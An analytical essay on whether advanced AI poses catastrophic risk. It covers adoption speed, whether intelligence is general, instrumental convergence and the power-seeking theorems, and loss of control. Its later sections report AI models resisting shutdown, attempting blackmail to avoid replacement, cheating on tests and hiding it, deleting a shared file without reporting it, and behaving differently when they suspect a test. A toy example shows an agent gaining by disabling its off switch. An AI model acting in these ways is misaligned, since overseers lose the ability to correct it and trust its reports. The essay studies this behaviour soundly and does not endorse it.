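Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several limits to invention, though their conclusion doesn't depend on them. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers, and the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years. New methods may also need more computing power than anyone can afford. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might remove these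 limits by doing AI research itself, but they think automation will more likely keep increasing gradually, as it has for years.

Products take longer to develop than methods because mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely test a bad driver on the road a million times. Much of the knowledge in a business is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. Test scores are a poor guide to a product's progress. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law much more than the skills lawyers use at work.

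Adoption is slowest where errors can kill. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Even in less dangerous work, many people may try AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by about 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

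Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power made little difference to measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them, and better motors would not have removed the need for these changes.

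Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power matters rather than intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI. They expect machines to greatly outperform such people in only a few tasks, mainly those where speed is decisive, as in chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

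### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis predictor, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These users didn't wait for a committee to buy and install software, because anyone who can write a message can use a chatbot.

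Such surveys count how many people use AI, but they don't measure how much users let it decide. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still signs the prescription, and will probably overrule the chatbot if it suggests something odd. The surveys show that general-purpose AI is spreading much faster than hospital software did in the 2010s, but not that it has already changed medicine or law very much. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between trying a tool and reorganising work around it still holds.

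The reply is stronger on the question of who needs to adopt AI for the outcome to be dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the important users are the laboratories, the government and the military. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. They also argue that the speed of invention matters little for risk, since most risk comes from deployment. But a laboratory that uses its newest model for its own research has already deployed it, even if no hospital or law firm has changed how it works. If the worry is that one organisation will race ahead, the 40 years that factories took to adapt to electricity are a poor guide to how soon that could happen.

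The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars took decades because they learned so little from each mile. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, and the group sees no reason why future AI should need more practice than a person does. This addresses how long AI takes to learn, but not how long it takes to prove that it is safe. American drivers cover about 80 million miles for every road death, so showing that a driverless car is safer takes a great deal of driving, however quickly its software learned. A regulator can require that evidence for cars, but no regulator requires it of an AI company testing a coding agent on its own servers.

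The two sides agree that AI research will probably speed up without a sudden break, but this leaves open how fast it will speed up. Exponential growth is also continuous, and it can become very fast. The AI Futures Project compares it to Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

The group is suspicious of claims that ability has a ceiling at the human level, because people differ so much from one another and keep improving their methods. Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which began around 1985, identified superforecasters who beat the earlier experts, and later methods of combining forecasts did better still. Anyone who had called the best method of 1980 the limit would have been wrong within a generation. The group admits that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room left for improvement. But an AI system could be better than people at finding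 flaws in their software even if it were no better at predicting elections.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI and people who use AI also has a weakness that tends to be hard to see in the examples. They concede that in chess a human partner can now do little better than accept the machine's move. In any field that reaches this point, a person working with AI is only as good as the AI. If the AI stops cooperating, people are left with their own abilities and whatever other AI systems still work for them. Those systems might be enough, particularly if they are nearly as capable, but then people would be protected by the balance between AI systems and very little by their own skill.

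### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The question of whether intelligence is one quantity came up again in 2026. On September 20, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker on the social network X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that formal debates reward clever insults more than truth, and made his case in writing instead.

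Pinker thinks that predictions of doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans to clever humans and then to superintelligent machines. In his view, every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. In the 2022 exchange with Aaronson, he had defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that there are therefore as many kinds of intelligence as goals and environments, and that nobody should care whether the best self-driving system would also make a good babysitter. He expected "just better and better gadgets" and no superintelligence.

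Alexander (2026) gives a much simpler answer in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argues that GPT-6, one of OpenAI's language models, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. The improvement will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level. He also reminds Pinker that in 2022, when sceptics were pointing out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after one was added to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid such blunders. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

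Alexander draws on psychology to argue that intelligence is more than a figure of speech. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single number called *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI: the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

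Pinker had already accepted *g* in 2022, but only as a statistical summary. He compared it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. That is a fair point about explanation, but horsepower is still a decent guide to which car will win a race, and Alexander is trying to predict performance. Alexander has the better case on this part of the dispute, since the same language models now do many of the jobs for which Pinker expected separate gadgets.

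The correlations between models' scores do not prove that the underlying skills are linked. Newer models have more computing power and more training data of nearly every kind, which could raise all their scores together even if the skills were separate. AI systems may therefore remain excellent at some tasks and poor at others for a long time. Such a system could still be dangerous, but to overpower people it would need several abilities at once, and a serious weakness in any of them might reveal what it was doing.

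### Does knowledge have to wait for experiments?

Pinker's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, which take time. In 2022 he wrote that making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because somebody still has to build the particle accelerators, launch the space probes and run the clinical trials. He added that there are so many possible theories that searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Aaronson replied that his imaginary sped-up Einstein would have Einstein's gift for knowing where to search as well as the extra speed. He had already conceded the point about experiments, since his Einstein has to wait what feels like an extremely long time for human physicists to report their results.

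How much Pinker's limit matters varies greatly by subject. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years even if AI designed the drug. Mathematics needs no experiments, so the Navier–Stokes result is good evidence of reasoning ability but not of how quickly AI could cure a disease. Hackers can test an attack on a copy of the target program in seconds. AI research falls somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers and take minutes to months. The limit is therefore strong in medicine and heavy industry, and much weaker in two of the areas that worry people most, cyberattacks and the research loop. Biological weapons are a mixed case, because much of the knowledge already exists but making and testing anything new requires laboratory work.

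Pinker (2026) returned to the argument on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He remarks that *AI 2027* had named 2027, then about six weeks away, as the most likely year, although its median dates were somewhat later. In the passage he quotes, AI kills humanity in mid-2030, so events in 2027 could not confirm or refute that part. They could test an earlier part, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research, and AI companies had already published some relevant measurements.

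### The figures of late 2026

AI agents have become much better at completing whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of real projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects where judges rate its work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

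A sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the view that AI does well on exams but improves only slowly at real work. The best agent still fails on most of the projects. If its chance of success were the same and independent each time, it would complete five in a row about 1% of the time, compared with about one in 100 million for the best agent of 2025. Even modest reliability on single projects can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing a long plan. An agent that can notice its mistakes and try again would do better than these figures suggest.

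OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) bears more directly on the feedback loop. The company estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models, an unevenness Pinker would expect.

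If research consisted entirely of such tasks, and people spent no time assigning them or checking the results, having agents complete 46% of them would make the same work about 1.9 times as fast. In practice, assigning and checking take time, and many research tasks take longer than four hours. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise may come from people learning what agents are good at. But the estimate could be too low in one respect, because agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

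Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in overall progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

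A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because if each advance is harder than the last, a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The October finding deserves more weight on acceleration, since it rests on a measured trend and the interview gives only an executive's judgement. The finding is weaker evidence about the future, because while people still steer most of the changes, partial automation would be expected to produce only a small speed-up, whether or not a large one is coming.

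Outside the laboratories, much of the extra coding done with AI does not reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, because besides writing the code, someone has to decide what is worth building, test it, release it and persuade people to use it.

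AI's effect on the whole economy is harder to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, and at that rate output per hour takes about 33 years to double. The figure doesn't suggest that AI has already transformed the economy, although it can't separate AI's contribution from other causes. It is also a national average, and AI laboratories employ so few people that their research could become several times faster with little visible effect on it.

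### Overpowering an institution

None of these measurements tests an agent against an opponent. A freelance client wants the project to succeed and will usually explain what is needed, whereas a bank or an army under attack changes its passwords, disconnects its machines and calls for help. A high score on the Remote Labor Index is evidence that an agent can plan and carry out varied work, as a takeover would require, but not that it could beat people trying to stop it. The adoption figures can't rule out a takeover either, because an AI system that broke into a power company would not need the company to have adopted AI.

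Slow adoption does protect people in one important way, by leaving them in charge of the physical economy for longer. Factories, power stations and transport change much more slowly than software, and the AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers than office work, though it doesn't think these barriers are insurmountable. While people run these industries, an AI system that wanted to take over would have to win their cooperation, deceive them or do without the things they control. If a research loop took AI from modest to extreme ability in a year or two, most of those people would still be in their jobs when it ended. But they could refuse to cooperate only if they understood what was happening and could act together.

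A system's access matters as much as its skill. An agent with the password to a company's payment system can do more damage than a much cleverer one that can only answer questions. Companies decide how much access to give, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be careful because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That motive weakens as agents improve. A firm has an obvious reason to keep its accounts away from an agent that fails on 97 projects out of 100, but much less reason once the agent does most jobs well, even if nobody knows what it would do with the extra access.

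## Whether AI systems would seek power their operators did not grant

A capable agent with wide access threatens humanity only if it uses that access against people. Those who worry about this mostly argue that a system with an ordinary or even trivial goal would have reasons to gather power, even if no one programmed it to seek power, and that greater intelligence would not improve the goal. Two philosophical claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, support this view, and some researchers have also tried to support it with mathematical theorems. Critics accept much of this but argue that it falls far short of showing that a takeover would follow.

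### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system with a great deal of this skill could use it to cure malaria or to calculate more and more digits of pi.

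The orthogonality thesis challenges a common hope that a machine clever enough to overpower people would also be clever enough to see why it shouldn't. A machine could see the reason and still not act on it. Similarly, an experienced fraudster may understand what is wrong with fraud, and his understanding of his victims makes him better at it. Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth must feel some pull to act on it. If they are right, a machine without that pull would lack a kind of moral understanding, but it could still have the superb planning ability that would make it dangerous.

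The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can be combined with bad goals, but it doesn't address how likely that combination is. Developers don't choose goals at random, and training may link ability with decent conduct in practice, since systems learn both partly from the same human writing. The thesis therefore gives no reason to expect bad goals from advanced AI, though it does mean that intelligence alone is no reason to expect good ones.

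### A harmless goal and an off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. He thought that without special precautions it would resist shutdown, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these would help it play chess. Bostrom's 2012 paper generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. It lists means that would serve very different goals, including self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Carlsmith relied on the thesis for two of his six premises, that alignment is difficult and that some deployed systems will seek power.

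Suppose an agent's only goal is to transcribe as many old letters from an archive as it can. It transcribes 1,000 a day and has ten days. There is a 20% chance that the staff will need the computer and switch the agent off after five days. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect to transcribe 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 9,000 letters. If it disables the switch, it will transcribe 10,000. The agent has a reason to disable the switch because it can't transcribe letters while it is off, not because it fears death or dislikes the staff.

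In this example, the reason to disable the switch is worth 1,000 letters. If disabling it took more than a day's work, the agent would do better to leave it alone. The agent would also do better to leave it alone if it valued following the staff's wishes more than 1,000 letters. An agent that was unsure which letters the staff wanted might welcome the interruption, since it would suggest that the work was going wrong. Instrumental convergence identifies a real incentive, but the size of that incentive and what the agent would weigh against it depend on the rest of the agent's goals.

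### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) put the idea in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function sets the reward it receives for each turn spent in a given state. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0, only the next state's reward counts, and close to 1, later rewards count nearly as much as earlier ones. An optimal agent follows the plan that earns the largest discounted total.

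In a very small world, an agent's first move is either to switch itself off for good or to enter a library. From the library it can stay or move on to a garden, where it then remains. Suppose the rewards for the three states are 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which state has which, so there are six possible assignments.

| Reward for being off | Reward for library | Reward for garden | Best plan for a patient agent |
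|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go through the library to the garden |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay in the library |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go through the library to the garden |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay in the library |

Staying on is best in four cases and switching off in two. The set-up favours staying on only because it leaves two places to end up instead of one. The result in the third row depends on how much the agent values later rewards, because it must spend a turn in the library, earning 1, before it reaches the garden. If the discount rate is below 0.5, switching off is better in that row, and each option is best in three cases.

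Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one branch contains a copy of every option on a second branch, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first branch as the second, at any discount rate. Staying in the library for ever is a copy of staying off for ever, and the garden is an extra option, so the theorem covers both the four-to-two result and the tie. The advantage can be very large. If the library led to 98 other places instead of one, switching off would be best for a sufficiently patient agent in only one case out of a hundred.

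They define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over the possible reward functions. In the small world, being off has a power of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The library has a power of about 2.67, because the agent can choose the better of two rewards. Power in this sense is a good position from which to pursue one's goals, whatever they are, so a hospital robot that keeps its battery charged is seeking power.

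The theorems apply to agents that act optimally, with all permutations of a reward function weighted equally. They don't model training, and they don't prove that such an agent would take anything from others. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### How much power an agent would want

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to support a forecast of disaster. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have a use for something without pursuing it, and may pursue it without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to keep receiving his salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because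 he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The existential argument depends on what he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Showing that AI systems will probably be misaligned does little to show that they would seek power, because misalignment can be slight. As Thorstad notes, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To be willing to disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about avoiding that outcome, or care about something else so much that nothing could outweigh it. The usual laboratory examples of misalignment are much milder and involve very simple systems. One program learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests, and another,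 rewarded for the height of a toy brick, tipped the brick on end instead of stacking it.

Thorstad expects language models to do better because they have a broad grasp of human morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, which few people doubted, but it is poor evidence of what an agent would do when a forbidden shortcut was available and nobody had raised the ethics of taking it.

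Thorstad's objections to the theorems are stronger. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that theorists imagine agents wise enough to overpower humanity but represent them with models too simple to capture human thought, let alone anything superior. The 2026 paper also objects to inferring what an agent is likely to do by shuffling its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of shuffling the values would make him a criminal. But his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling, so adding possible crimes makes him no more likely to commit one.

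Thorstad also shows how easily the counting argument can be reversed. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would choose Dreamland over the real world. Either designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but accepting it means admitting that the number of states is weak evidence of what an intelligent agent will do.

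The best reply to the shuffling objection is that training doesn't completely settle an agent's values. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) considers all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. It assumes that the agent has learned one of these goals and proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The proof needs simplifying assumptions about how training selects a goal from the set. Thorstad would presumably dispute those assumptions, since he thinks capable systems trained on reasonable data will learn reasonable values. Even so, the argument is now about trained agents rather than all imaginable ones.

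Dreamland weakens the theorem more than the informal argument. The letter-transcribing agent has a reason to want more computers because they would let it transcribe more letters, and this reasoning doesn't depend on counting states. Thorstad's standard, that a wide range of agents would seek power on a catastrophic scale, may also be higher than the argument requires. If only one in a thousand separately trained systems would do so, the standard would not be met, but the chance of at least one among 50 such systems would still be about 5%. Whether that system could succeed is a separate question, and the other 49 might help to stop it.

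### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence. He asked whether a rational agent whose basic desires were random would still be biased towards some choices. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

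A simple example reproduces the bias against chance. An agent chooses among two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and the value of each of the four outcomes is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, which is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so it is the best choice about 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain outcome. The bias is real but small, and most agents with random desires would gain nothing from conquering the planet.

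The bias towards keeping choices open agrees with Turner's theorem and gives an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, but not obviously a reason to disempower people. Thorstad cites Gallow's observation that disempowering them could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

Gallow's random agents include many that would rather have less money or fewer computers. A defender of instrumental convergence can answer that nobody will build an agent with random desires. Companies train agents to write working software, win customers and solve scientific problems, and more resources help with nearly all of that. This is a good answer, but it no longer derives the danger from rationality alone, which was the original aim. The same companies also train their agents to be honest and to accept correction. Experiments are needed to find out how an agent trained for all of these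 things would trade one off against another.

### Shutdown, blackmail and cheating in tests

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US nonprofit, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere. In some conditions they did so up to 97% of the time. This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, although training that heavily rewards finishing tasks would also explain it. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the models would have tried to keep running after the last problem.

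In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study for Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed 16 models in a fictional company where the model could read staff emails. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. In a variant that asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the percentages don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. They do show that a model's conduct can depend heavily on whether it appears to recognise a test.

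Most of the later experiments measure cheating, often called "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task properly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an earlier Palisade experiment in which models had to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The older o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 36% of 123 runs.

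In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger test that month, examined whether a simple ban on cheating would help. It gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

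The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated on some of the tasks they passed, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. This counts against Thorstad's hope that moral understanding will be enough, since these models could surely have explained what the rule meant. But the instructions also prevented about three-quarters of the cheating, which is hard to reconcile with the view that agents pursue their score whatever anyone tells them.

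Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted and 34% if an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs many agents together could therefore see far more misconduct than tests of single agents would suggest.

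The broadest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan released in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table gives a selection of the results.

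| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so cheating does not simply increase with ability, and the differences between developers suggest that training has a large effect. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but a model may still recognise a test.

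### Why cheating is weak evidence of power-seeking

An agent seeks power when it acquires resources, access or influence beyond what its operators granted. Cheating may involve this, but usually the agent takes a shortcut to the score and stops. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report doing so. This was reckless, but the agent gained nothing it could use later. Better evidence would be an agent that, in many unrelated tasks, took access the task didn't require or kept the access after the task was over.

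A system with long-term ambitions and a system that had only learned to get good marks with little effort might both cheat, so catching one cheating does little to tell them apart. Low cheating rates are also ambiguous, because an ambitious system would have good reason to behave well whenever it might be in a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate is good news for people who want their work done honestly, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do with a real chance to gain power.

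Others take cheating more seriously. Cawley (2026) quotes this view in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat at a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The Anthropic result is more relevant here because the misconduct spread beyond cheating, whereas Vaid's agents only cheated again. Neither result shows an agent working towards lasting power.

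Observations of everyday use also support this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes systems whose work looks better than it is, especially on tasks that are hard to check. In the LessWrong discussion of it, one commenter listed some reassurances, including that current systems don't generally try to influence the world beyond their task, for instance by quietly steering money towards causes they favour. Another commenter doubted some of the other items on the list. When Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in 2026, the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed its own security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". These behaviours can cause serious damage, but none of them requires a plan to keep power.

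The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. No company found clear evidence of agents seeking power over the long term in their normal work, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-generated summary. This finding is more relevant to power-seeking than any cheating rate, but it relies on companies noticing behaviour that a capable agent would try to hide.

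### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to July 15, raised the rating to "low". It argues, among other things, that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been detected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment. It also acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example because models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or because their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow.

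On October 20, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

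METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. METR accepted Anthropic's rating but rejected much of the reasoning behind it, which suggests little obvious motive to flatter the company, so the agreement deserves some weight. But the agreement is about the models' capabilities, and it is little evidence of how the models would use them.

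METR's other work helps show what "limited" means. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the risk report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had evaluated had solved, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

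Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that same month, so the verdict on the July models did not cover its newest ones. As models improve, their limited ability will provide less reassurance, and reassurance will have to come more from evidence about their aims and from safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues found neither the evidence nor the safeguards convincing. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

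## Whether failures after deployment can be caught and reversed

When nobody can be sure what goal an AI system is pursuing, the risk depends heavily on whether people can undo the damage it does. People made most technologies safe by learning from their failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, operators grounded the rest, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they built passenger aircraft. They could do this because the crashes had killed only the people on board and the remaining Comets could not resist being grounded.

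People who consider the risk existential think a sufficiently capable AI system could remove the chance to correct a failure, because its engineers might discover that its aims were wrong only after losing the power to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that practice on weaker systems can't fully prepare engineers for this. A failure could be irreversible without killing anyone straight away if people notice it too late, lack the means to stop the system, or find that stopping it would do more harm than they can accept.

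### What losing control means

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and many other experts, defines loss of control as a situation where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this definition and treats the two cases very differently. If people can still regain control, they need a plan to contain the system, eliminate it and rebuild. The harm could be terrible, but it would still be bounded. If they can't regain control, no such plan can help, and only what they did beforehand is useful. This would not necessarily lead to extinction, but people would have to live with the result indefinitely.

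Safeguards can affect which failures are possible to reverse. An AI system operating worldwide would depend on data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, so people could contain it by shutting some of these down. They would have to remove the system before switching everything back on, because a hostile system might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices. Gruetzemacher recommends safeguards that rely on physical limits, such as manual shut-offs for energy infrastructure, which an AI system could not hack. The system could still try to persuade the operator not to use them, but this would be much more likely to fail or be discovered than hacking.

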